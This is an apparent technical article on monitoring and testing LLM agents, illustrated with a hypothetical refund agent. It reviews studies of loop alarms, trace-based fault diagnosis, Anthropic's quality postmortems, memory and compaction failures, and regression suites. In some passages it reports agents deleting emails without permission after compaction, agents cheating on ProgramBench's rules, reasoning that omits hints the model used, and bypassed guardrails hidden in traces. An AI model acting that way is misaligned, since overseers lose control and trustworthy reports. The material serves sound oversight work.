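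The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An amendment, reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), moved the start of this duty to December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. A refund agent probably belongs to neither group.

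### Loops, errors and cost

Ordinary code can compute many indicators while a run is still going on, because they need only counts and times.

| Indicator | How to compute it | Warning sign in the shop | Possible harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-error rate | Failed tool calls divided by all tool calls | 2 of 8 calls fail, or 25% | A short outage from which the agent recovers |
| Retries | Repeats of a failed call | The harness sends a refund again after a timeout | A repeated lookup, which changes nothing |
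| Loops | The same call with the same inputs three times, or two calls in alternation | The agent looks up order 4471 five times | The agent is waiting for a payment to clear |
| Run length | Number of steps | 20 steps instead of six | An order with twelve items |
| Cost | Tokens and paid calls, multiplied by their prices | Ten times the usual cost | A customer pastes in a long receipt |

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, measured how well such indicators predict failure. They built a system in which one agent chose the next action, another searched the web, and a third processed files and ran code. It attempted 165 GAIA questions, taking at most eight steps on each. The software raised a warning when the system repeated an action, alternated between two actions, found no new information for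 several steps, or hit a series of tool errors. The system produced an answer it marked as usable in 98 runs, and the other 67 failed or stopped without one.

Whether a run had any warning correlated with failure at 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.39 for the tool-error rate, 0.27 for the number of tokens and 0.18 for the number of tool calls. The published counts imply that 83 runs had a warning, made up of 56 of the 67 failures (84%) and 27 of the 98 usable runs (a false alarm rate of 28%).

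The detection rate is inflated because the harness ended some runs for looping, so the warning and the failure were partly the same event. The false alarm rate may also be too high, because a usable answer was not necessarily correct. Li and colleagues graded 30 of the usable answers and found only 12 correct, so a warning on one of the other 18 may have been justified.

Warnings often came early enough to save money. In failed runs with a warning, the system used an average of 58.1% of its tokens after the first one. But if the harness had stopped every run at its first warning, it would also have lost the 27 usable answers. In one of those runs, on butterfat standards for ice cream, the code tool failed three times, but the system still reached an answer that its sources supported well. Another run had no tool errors and ended normally, but almost nothing the system had read supported its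 answer.

After a warning, it is therefore better for the system to change its approach than to stop. In a trial on ten questions, Li and colleagues had the system vary its searches after a loop warning and open a source after a warning about missing evidence. It produced usable answers to eight of the ten, compared with 53 out of 86 for questions of the same difficulty in the main experiment. Ten questions are too few to show that the change caused the improvement.

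### Locating a fault from a trace

After an alarm, someone has to find out which part failed. In their survey *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional monitoring can find unusual patterns in logs but is inadequate for failures specific to agents, such as a bad plan. A language model could look for such failures in the trace. A recent experiment tested how well this works for faults in the surrounding system.

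In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five applications in which several agents work together, such as one that writes database queries and another that assesses job candidates. The faults included failed tools, 15-second delays, repeated calls, altered tool results, and requests sent to the wrong agent. All the agents ran on one local model at temperature zero. The researchers ran five tasks for every combination of application and fault, and ran the same tasks without a fault, which gave 250 faulty traces and 25 healthy ones. They removed all signs of the injection and asked five language models to name the fault type and the component where it occurred.

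The length of the traces was itself an obstacle to diagnosis. A typical full trace had about 108,000 tokens, and the longest had about 638,000. The researchers therefore also made a short version of each trace, with one line per span giving the span's name, status, duration, output size, number of identical repeats, and the start of its output. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the five models, did about as well with the short versions as with the full traces, at roughly a ninth of the cost.

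DeepSeek named the right fault type in only 24.8% of the faulty traces, and the four smaller models did so in 13.6% to 19.2%. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time. DeepSeek named the right component 31% of the time, and both the right type and the right component 22% of the time.

With three guesses per trace, each model included the right answer for at least 23 of the 25 tool failures, in which a tool returned an error. No model did so for more than one of the 25 bypassed guardrails. In these cases, a safety check should have blocked a request, but the fault changed its verdict to "pass". The trace records a pass, just as it would for an acceptable request, so only someone who knows the policy can tell the difference.

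Some of the poor results come from the models, not the traces. DeepSeek included the right answer for only two of the 25 loops, although the short version printed the number of repeats. The researchers confirmed that every loop trace contained at least three identical calls, so a simple counter would have found every loop. It might also have raised false alarms, since healthy software may check a queue repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work, so their scores don't show how much of this diagnosis ordinary code could do.

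A healthy trace of the same task helps identify faults that only show up by comparison. In the experiment, adding one raised Qwen3-14B's success rate when allowed three guesses by 55 percentage points for oversized tool responses and 35 points for slow tools. The success rate did not improve for bypassed guardrails, and it fell for altered results. The shop could keep a good trace of a kettle refund for comparison. Live requests rarely match a stored one exactly, so the comparison would be rougher than in the experiment.

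Larger models seldom mistook a healthy run for a faulty one. Qwen3-14B recognized 24 of the 25 healthy traces, and DeepSeek recognized 22. The sample is small, so even with one error in 25, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. DeepSeek's individual diagnoses were also unstable. On a second run, its first choice changed on 48% of the traces, although its overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

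### An audit by users of Claude Code

People outside the company that makes an agent can also find changes in its behavior if they keep its logs. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo complained publicly that Claude Code had become unfit for complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her from her GitHub account. According to InfoQ, she audited 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away.

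*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), gives the same totals and the details behind them. According to its introduction, Claude produced the analysis from his data, so it is unclear whose sessions these were. Its most useful indicator is the number of files the agent read per edit. Computing this ratio doesn't require judging whether any edit was correct.

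| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These are large changes, but the sample and the work changed too. Going by the percentages, there were only about 1,200 edits in the earliest period and about 15,000 in the last. In early March, the user went from at most three sessions at a time to ten or more, across ten projects. An agent might reasonably read less in some projects than in others, and a person supervising ten sessions may interrupt more abruptly. A comparison within one project would have been stronger evidence.

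Another of the audit's indicators is much weaker. A script detected phrases such as "should I continue?" and prevented the agent from stopping early. It triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script because of the problem and added each phrase after an incident, so the zero count before then is little evidence of how the agent used to behave.

The audit blamed a change that hid the model's written reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display and that the model reasoned as much as before. An analysis of stored sessions would find no reasoning text because the software had stopped saving it. That objection does not apply to the audit's estimate that the typical length of the reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February, when the text was still visible. Cherny named a plausible cause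 for that drop: on February 9, the new default let the model decide how long to reason.

Anthropic's later account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, confirms that users found the agent less intelligent after the March cut in default reasoning, and that a separate bug made it forgetful, repetitive and prone to odd tool choices. It does not confirm that hiding the reasoning did any harm, and it doesn't explain the fall in file reads. InfoQ writes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found. The dates fit less well, because the ratio had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest of those changes. The logs are good evidence that the agent's behavior changed in these projects, but not of why it changed.

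The shop can use the same kind of ratio. If the agent used to read the policy before 99% of refunds and now does so before 70%, an engineer should investigate even if no customer has complained.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier case in which the company's own checks missed a decline in response quality for weeks. Three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models caused the decline.

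On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up those servers for an upcoming version that could take inputs of up to a million tokens, and ordinary requests got worse answers there. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to them, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform on September 16 and on Amazon's on September 18.

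About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small error rate can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests went wrong independently, someone who sent 100 would have a 55% chance of at least one error. The actual errors were not independent, because follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had long runs of poor answers while others had none.

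On August 25, Anthropic introduced an error in the settings of servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

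The remaining fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed in the same week. Engineers had known since December 2024 that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they had added a workaround. In August they believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It reversed the change for all three in September, then switched to an exact method.

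Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and gave each change to a small group of users. The evaluations failed to show the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and completes the task. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It didn't run them continuously on the servers that customers used, which are the only place a routing error occurs.

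The postmortem doesn't give the exact reason the problem went unnoticed in the small trial releases, but it may have affected too few requests. In a trial with 1,000 Sonnet 4 requests, only about eight would have gone to the wrong server, and some of those would have received acceptable answers. The traffic change that made the problem much worse came more than three weeks later.

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. Their reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and many users had no trouble. Anthropic had no clear way to connect the reports with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on live systems. It also added a simple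 output check for unexpected characters, which would catch the Thai words.

### Small faults in large averages

An average over all requests hides a fault that affects few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests succeed 50% of the time and all others 80% (Anthropic published no such figures). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points, from 80% to 79.76%. Even in the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it would fall by only 4.8 points.

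A drop of 0.24 points is almost impossible to see in ordinary tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 436,000 graded runs before the change and as many after it.

A comparison by server type shows the full 30-point gap, and about 40 graded runs from each type would be enough to detect it. Only 0.8% of requests reach the wrong type, so it would take roughly 5,000 requests to get 40 such runs. This is far fewer than 436,000, but the comparison is possible only if each trace records the server.

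The shop can compare its results in the same way by model version, prompt version, tool version or type of request. More comparisons make a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. An engineer who finds a gap should confirm it on new runs before blaming the server.

### Why most alarms are false

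When faults are rare, most alerts from even a fairly accurate alarm are false. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's 10,000 runs are faulty, and an alarm flags 82% of the faulty runs and 14% of the fault-free ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty runs | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| Healthy runs | 1,372 | 8,428 | 9,800 |
| All runs | 1,536 | 8,464 | 10,000 |

Only 164 of the 1,536 alarms, about one in nine, are real. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the shop will spend 128 hours to find 164 faulty runs and still miss 36. Reviewers who find nothing wrong eight times out of nine may also start to dismiss alarms without reading the trace.

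The same alarm can look much better in a test because researchers usually include many failures. In the wasted-computation study by Li and colleagues, 41% of the runs failed, and 67% of the runs with a warning had failed. If the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same in a shop where 2% of runs fail, about one warning in 17 would be real.

Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting a few more faults. If the alarm caught every faulty run but still flagged 14% of healthy ones, about one alarm in eight would be real. If it still caught 82% of faulty runs but flagged only 1% of healthy ones, 63% of its 262 alarms would be real. Running a more expensive check on the runs flagged by the original alarm has a similar effect. Suppose an LLM judge with access to the payment records confirms 90% of the real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. A person then has about 216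 runs to review, 68% of them faulty. The gain will be smaller if whatever caused a false alarm also causes the judge to confirm it.

Even if an alarm is unreliable for single runs, its daily count can still be useful. If the share of faulty runs doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected number of alarms per day rises from 1,536 to 1,672. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 36 from day to day, if runs are independent and the mix of requests stays the same. The rise of 136 would stand out, although most of the alarms would still be false. The shop could then check the version fields for a change that might explain the rise.

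### What the records leave out

Privacy limits how much engineers can read. Anthropic restricts access to conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 this protected users but also kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The shop's traces contain names, addresses, complaints and perhaps card details. The shop can mask card numbers and limit who may open a trace, but any text it removes might have explained a failure.

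A trace shows what the software recorded, which may not be what happened. If the order tool returns "clock" for an item that was a kettle, the trace will correctly show that the tool returned "clock", but not that the answer was wrong. Some failures therefore leave nothing unusual in any log.

The agent's written reasons need particular caution because they are its own account of what it did. Commenters under Cherny's reply cited earlier Anthropic research in which models received hints and used them to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. Some logging tools also use another model to infer, from the agent's inputs and outputs, reasons that the agent never wrote. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* points out that these inferred reasons are even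 further from direct evidence.

Written reasons can still help an engineer decide where to look. If the refund agent writes "I checked the policy, and the kettle is within 30 days", the engineer can search the trace for a call to the policy tool. The harness records each call when it runs the tool, so the record doesn't depend on what the model wrote. If the trace has no such call, the agent did not check the policy in that run.

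## Checks on memory and carried-over context

A trace can show that the agent read a stored note before it acted, but not that the note was correct. "Memory" covers three kinds of text that fail in different ways.

The context window is the text the model receives on one call, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results. When a conversation approaches the window's maximum length, the harness usually asks a model to summarize the history, then continues from the summary alone. Engineers call this compaction. Most harnesses do it at 90% to 95% of the limit, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Notes stored outside the window, in files or a database, last from one session to the next. As Zhou and colleagues describe, the harness retrieves only the notes that seem relevant to the current request.

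### One corrected address

Suppose the shop sends a courier to collect the leaking kettle. The order lists the customer's address as 5 Oak Street, but she writes, "I've moved. Please collect it from 18 Mill Road." Each kind of memory can fail here in four ways.

| | Lost | Distorted | Outdated | Wrong source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | The harness cuts the oldest messages, including hers | The model copies the address as 81 Mill Road | The model uses the order record, which still has Oak Street | The model treats the order's address as one she confirmed |
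| Summary | "Customer wants the kettle collected", with no address | "Collect from the new address" | A later summary repeats Oak Street from an earlier one | Oak Street appears as her choice, though the agent suggested it |
| Stored notes | The system never saves the correction, or the search misses it | An address for one collection becomes her permanent address | Both addresses remain, and the search returns Oak Street | The agent saves its own guess as her statement |

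*MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, includes an example of distortion in which a woman writes to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The memory system returned a note that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when the right answer was no.

### Instructions lost in summaries

Customers also set limits on what the agent may do, such as "Don't send the courier until I confirm the day." A summary can omit such a limit and still describe the task correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent that could read and delete emails. A scripted user asked it to suggest deletions and added, "don't act until I tell you to." After 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized the history, and the user sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary,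 but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction straight after the summary, unauthorized deletions fell to 13 sessions. The summary may also have changed the task. In one session, a request for suggestions became a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

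In a larger set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Salle and colleagues found smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. The figures differ partly because Wang and colleagues put a single instruction at the start of a very long history and mainly used small open models. The real sessions also included many statements of what to build, and summaries omitted only 6% of those, compared with 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

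When a harness summarizes an agent's conversation, the summary may leave out rules, and the finished product may not show it. On ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program under three rules against copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The scores of the models with the largest context windows hardly changed when the harness summarized more often. The agent could reread its code from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

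Wang and colleagues suggest keeping lasting instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any such instruction to the list, which the harness appends to the summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions, and compliance on a two-option test rose from about 54% to at least 93%. The shop could use ordinary code for the few fields that matter most, such as the collection address and whether the customer has confirmed the day.

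Nobody can find such errors from the summary alone, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out. "Collect the kettle from 5 Oak Street" looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the correction, so the harness should keep the original history for comparison. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests how summarizing affects the agent's work on the task. It takes long runs that succeeded, summarizes each one partway through, and has the agent finish from the summary.

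### Stored notes, stage by stage

A wrong answer about a fact the system should remember doesn't show whether the system failed to save, update, find or use that fact. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore inspected memory systems after every session. They generated about 30,000 rounds of conversation for 20 simulated users, with a key of 14,948 facts. GPT-4o compared each system's notes with the key and graded the answers to 3,467 questions. The table covers five of the six systems and omits a variant of Mem0 that scored about the same as Mem0.

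| System | Facts stored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Supermemory and Mem0 look equal on the final questions, although Mem0 made one and a half times as many correct updates. Most updates were missed because the system had never stored the original fact. Some may also be search failures, since the test checked only the ten notes most relevant to each update.

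A system that stores more can also store more false information. In some conversations, the assistant made a false remark about the user, who didn't react. MemOS ignored only 45% of these remarks, while Memobase, which stored the least, ignored 81%. The shop's agent could make the same error if it wrongly remarked that the customer lives on Oak Street and then saved this as something she said.

Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, so an independent comparison would be useful. The weakest stage depends on the system. *SAGE* (2026), which describes another memory system, traced 39 errors on HaluMem's questions about changed facts. In 36 of them, the system had stored the relevant notes, but they didn't reach the model.

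*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to divide errors between writing notes, searching them, and using the text found. The tester asks the same questions with the agent's normal memory, then with a perfect search of its notes, and then with the original messages. Suppose the shop's agent gives the right address for 60 of 100 customers normally, for 75 with the perfect search, and for 95 with the original messages. Searching then accounts for 15 of the 40 errors, writing for 20, and the model's use of the text for 5.

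Zhu and colleagues ran ten memory systems through 50 sessions each, and none was best at everything. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, a system that searched the raw messages lost no facts but gave an old value for 54% of the facts that had changed. Another system, which kept rewriting its notes, gave an old value for only 4%, but in another part of the test its notes had lost 97% of the facts by the end.

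An engineer can trace a single wrong answer backward in the order that *MemDoctor* (2026) uses. If the retrieved notes don't contain Mill Road, the engineer searches the other notes, then earlier versions of the notes. If none of them contains it, the system never saved the correction.

### Reading back, planting facts and comparing records

The simplest check is to save a note, read it back immediately and compare it with the original, which catches a failed or incomplete write. The harness should also log every attempt to save. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) reports 85 failures in a memory system used for months of software development, 20 of them on its first day, when Windows text settings rejected real transcripts. These failures were visible because each run left a record, but an unforeseen kind of failure could still have left none.

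Reading a note back doesn't detect an address that was already wrong when the harness saved it. Fetching the note by its number also doesn't test the search, so the harness should search for it with a question such as "Where should the courier go?"

To test memory, a tester can plant a known fact in a conversation and ask for it many steps later. The test should continue past at least one summary, and the planted fact should change along the way. A direct question is easier than a real task, because it names the fact that the agent needs. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where a user's circumstances change without an explicit correction. For example, someone who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized in 92% of cases that the old fact no longer held. It used the new fact in 71% of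 tasks that depended on it, but in only 30% when the request was based on the old one.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which an agent recalled a preference when asked but didn't act on it. The shop should therefore give the agent a change of address, later ask it to book the courier, and check the address in the booking call.

Code can also compare stored values with the source of record, the database that the shop treats as authoritative. If a note has Oak Street and the database has Mill Road, one of them is wrong. But the database may be the outdated one if the customer told the agent about her move and nobody updated her account. A program that copied the database's address into the note would then undo her correction. Many useful facts, such as the leak in the kettle, have no other record to compare with.

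### Dates and labels

Every note should carry its date, source and status, as in "18 Mill Road, from the customer's message of October 5, replaces 5 Oak Street." Without a status, old and new notes can remain side by side. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that searches for related notes when new information arrives. The search returned the old note among the top three results in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of these old notes as needing an update.

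The team that designed the benchmark also built a prototype that marks notes as active or stale and blocks old values when the current one is unknown. Using GPT-4o-mini, the prototype scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the conversations without a memory system. It scored only 32% to 43% on tasks that depended on a change without mentioning it. These scores may favor the prototype because the same team designed the test.

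Software can replace an old value only if it recognizes that two statements concern the same fact, even when they share no words, as with "my new flat" and "18 Mill Road". *StaleBench* (2026) measures this problem. A false match can destroy a good note. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated hiking preference. Marking the old note as replaced is safer than deleting it, because an engineer can reverse the change. Dates can also cause errors. If a customer mentions in October where she lived in May, a system that always uses the newest note would send the courier to her May address.

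### Memory on, off and aged

The shop can run the same task with memory on and with memory off. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) sorts the results into cases where memory improved the answer, worsened it, left it unchanged, or changed it without affecting whether it was correct. The shop can also test with aged memory, which has already been used for weeks of ordinary requests. If the agent books the right collection in 70% of runs without memory, 95% with fresh memory and 60% with aged memory, the old notes have become harmful.

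A tester can isolate the effect of an event by comparing two copies of the same history, one with the event and one without. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model in one copy at session 30 and left the other copy alone. In one memory system that started with Claude Haiku 4.5, the copy with the replaced model lost 64 percentage points more of the stored facts than the other copy did. This test covers only the histories the tester has built, and it needs repeated runs.

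### The Claude Code caching fault

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit and tool call. On March 26, 2026, a bug began removing most of this reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude Code seem forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains the cause.

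Anthropic's servers cache text they have already processed and can reuse it when requests follow each other closely, as long as the start of the new request matches the cached text. After a period without activity, the servers discard the cached text, so the next request is a cache miss and they have to process the whole history again. InfoQ reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny in which a user with 900,000 tokens of history returns after an hour, and a single message consumes a significant part of the usage limit. Anthropic decided to shorten the first request after such a break by removing old reasoning from it. The harness should then have resumed sending the full reasoning history.

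Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, every later request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning, which made the model seem forgetful to users. For example, the model might work out that a slow function had to stay slow because another program relied on its timing. Two turns later that reasoning would be gone, although the code and the user's messages remained, and the model might "fix" the function. If the user sent a message in the middle of a tool call, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

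Removing the reasoning also changed text that the servers had cached, so later requests missed the cache. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which test small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product) and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions resumed after an hour, whereas an automated test usually starts a new session and finishes within minutes. Even a test of a resumed session would have passed if it examined only the first request, where removing the reasoning was correct. The API processed Claude Code's requests as specified, so testing the API alone would not have revealed the bug.

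Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to find. One affected message queues on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave the faulty code to two models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

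To check that one idle hour causes only one clearing, as intended, a tester holds a short conversation, moves the software's clock forward by 61 minutes and sends three more messages. The tester then records each instruction to clear and counts the blocks of reasoning that reach the model. If every turn adds one block, the results should be as follows.

| Request after the break | Clearing instruction: intended | Clearing instruction: with the bug | Blocks: intended | Blocks: with the bug |
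| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | At least 2 | 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | At least 3 | 1 |

The second request exposes the bug. The tester should use the public build with its normal settings, since differences in the internal setup helped hide the bug. An alarm on cache misses could also have helped, because in a healthy session the misses should stop soon after the break.

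Planting a fact in a user's message would probably not have exposed this bug, because the messages stayed in the history. Only the model's reasoning disappeared, so a test had to check whether the reasoning was still there.

### Why short tests say little about long use

Many memory faults occur only after a trigger, such as a full context window, an hour's break or a second version of a fact. A six-step refund task includes none of these triggers, so even 300 runs without an error don't show how the system will handle a conversation long enough to need a summary.

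Losses can also build up from one summary to the next, but not at the constant rate assumed in the earlier calculation for 50 steps. In the ProgramBench runs, the first summary omitted 31% of the rules, and about 36% of the rules were left after ten summaries. Less than 3% would have been left if every summary had omitted 31% of what remained. The average combines a model that loses nearly all the rules with one that keeps most of them, so a tester can't use the average loss in the first summary to predict how many rules a particular model will keep by the tenth.

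Long histories can also change how systems compare. Chen and colleagues lengthened each user's history from about 160,000 tokens to a million by adding irrelevant conversations. The share of facts that Mem0 stored fell from 42.9% to 3.2%, and its share of correct answers fell from 53.0% to 28.1%. MemOS's share of correct answers fell only from 67.2% to 64.4%, so its lead over Mem0 grew from 14 percentage points to 36.

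The shop can reduce the work of long tests by replaying old requests to build up the memory, or by lowering the limit so the harness summarizes after 20 messages. But short histories are easier to summarize. In one set of agent conversations, Wang and colleagues found that retention of instructions reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, while one of the better methods kept only 36% at 100,000. Lowering the limit can expose a broken mechanism, but the shop still needs some full-length runs to estimate how often an address is lost.

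## Regression checks after a change

A regression check compares a changed system with its earlier version on a fixed set of tasks to find out whether everything that used to work still does. For example, if the shop gives its refund agent a newer model, the agent may solve more requests overall but mishandle gift cards, which it handled well before.

A regression suite consists mostly of tasks that the system already passes, while a capability benchmark needs tasks that current systems often fail, because it measures how much a system can do. Anthropic recommends keeping the pass rate of a regression suite close to 100% and starting capability tests at a low pass rate. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, developers can move it into the regression suite. A drop from 100% to 97% on a regression suite is a reason to investigate, even though 97% would be an excellent score on most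 benchmarks.

A model that is better overall can still be worse at particular things. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva et al., 2025) compared the Python code that successive models wrote. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports and declarations its code needed. Code from GPT-4o-mini was up to 80% worse in running time than code from GPT-4o. More recent upgrades show the same pattern.

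### From frozen tasks to a decision

For the shop, a regression check has six steps.

1. Choose the tasks. They should include the agent's core work, such as refunding one item to a card, and past failures, such as the $65 refund.
2. Freeze them. Save each request together with the orders, policy page and stored notes it depends on, and the rule for grading the result. If an LLM judge does the grading, keep its model and prompt fixed too.
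3. Record a baseline by running the current version several times on every task.
4. Rerun the suite after any change to the model, prompt, tools, document store or harness.
5. Compare the results overall, by type of request and task by task.
6. Accept the change, or go back to the old version while an engineer investigates.

The shop should also run its suite on a schedule, because the model or the policy page can change while the shop's own code stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that in a regulated field such as clinical research, a large enough shift in behavior may oblige the company to reassess the product or notify the regulator. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* (continuous integration, or testing every code change automatically) recommends running the suite both on a schedule and after every change to the files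 that steer an agent. It also recommends that the team responsible for an incident add a permanent test for it to the suite.

An old baseline can be misleading. If the order database has become slower since March, a new prompt tested in October may look worse than the March results even if the prompt is no worse. Running the old and new versions on the same day avoids this, as long as the old version still exists. If a shop rents its model, the provider may have retired the old model. Going back to the old version also doesn't reverse refunds already paid or remove notes that the new version saved in memory.

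### Comparing results instead of wording

Many conventional tests compare a program's output with a stored copy. For the refund agent, such a test can give the wrong result. If the old version wrote "I have refunded $40 to your card" and the new one writes "Your $40 refund is on its way", the test fails even though the customer got the right refund. If the new version repeats the old sentence but never calls the refund tool, the test passes.

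The order number, the amount and the card should match exactly in every run, so Bhardwaj (2026) goes too far in *AgentAssay* by calling equality tests meaningless for agents. His reason is that the same request can lead to different tools, reasoning and answers. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which ran each task ten times, agents had an average consistency score of 0.87 for the sequence of tools they called and 0.69 for the values they passed to those tools. The values that differed included search queries, date formats and the phrasing of messages. A test can therefore require the exact amount but allow any wording in a policy search. Tool sequences varied less, but requiring an exact sequence would still reject some good runs.

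Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes a test that ignores wording. It asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and fails the agent if it answers without calling the web search tool. The test is easy to run and catches an agent that guesses, but it would pass one that searches and then misreads the forecast, so it needs a second condition on the answer. In the shop, the final-state check supplies that condition, and the trace shows whether the customer agreed before the money moved.

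Even under good conditions, a task may pass in one run and fail in the next, so the check has to compare success rates. Bhardwaj defines a regression as a success rate more than a chosen margin below the baseline. He also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail.

### How many runs a small fall takes

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 80% of runs and a new prompt lowers this to 77%. For a shop with a thousand refunds a day, that means 30 more failures a day. The number of runs needed to detect such a fall is approximately

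n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

for each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%. With 0.80 and 0.77, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.337/0.0009, or about 2,900 runs of each version.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Runs needed per version |
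| --- | --- |
| 60% | 80 |
| 70% | 290 |
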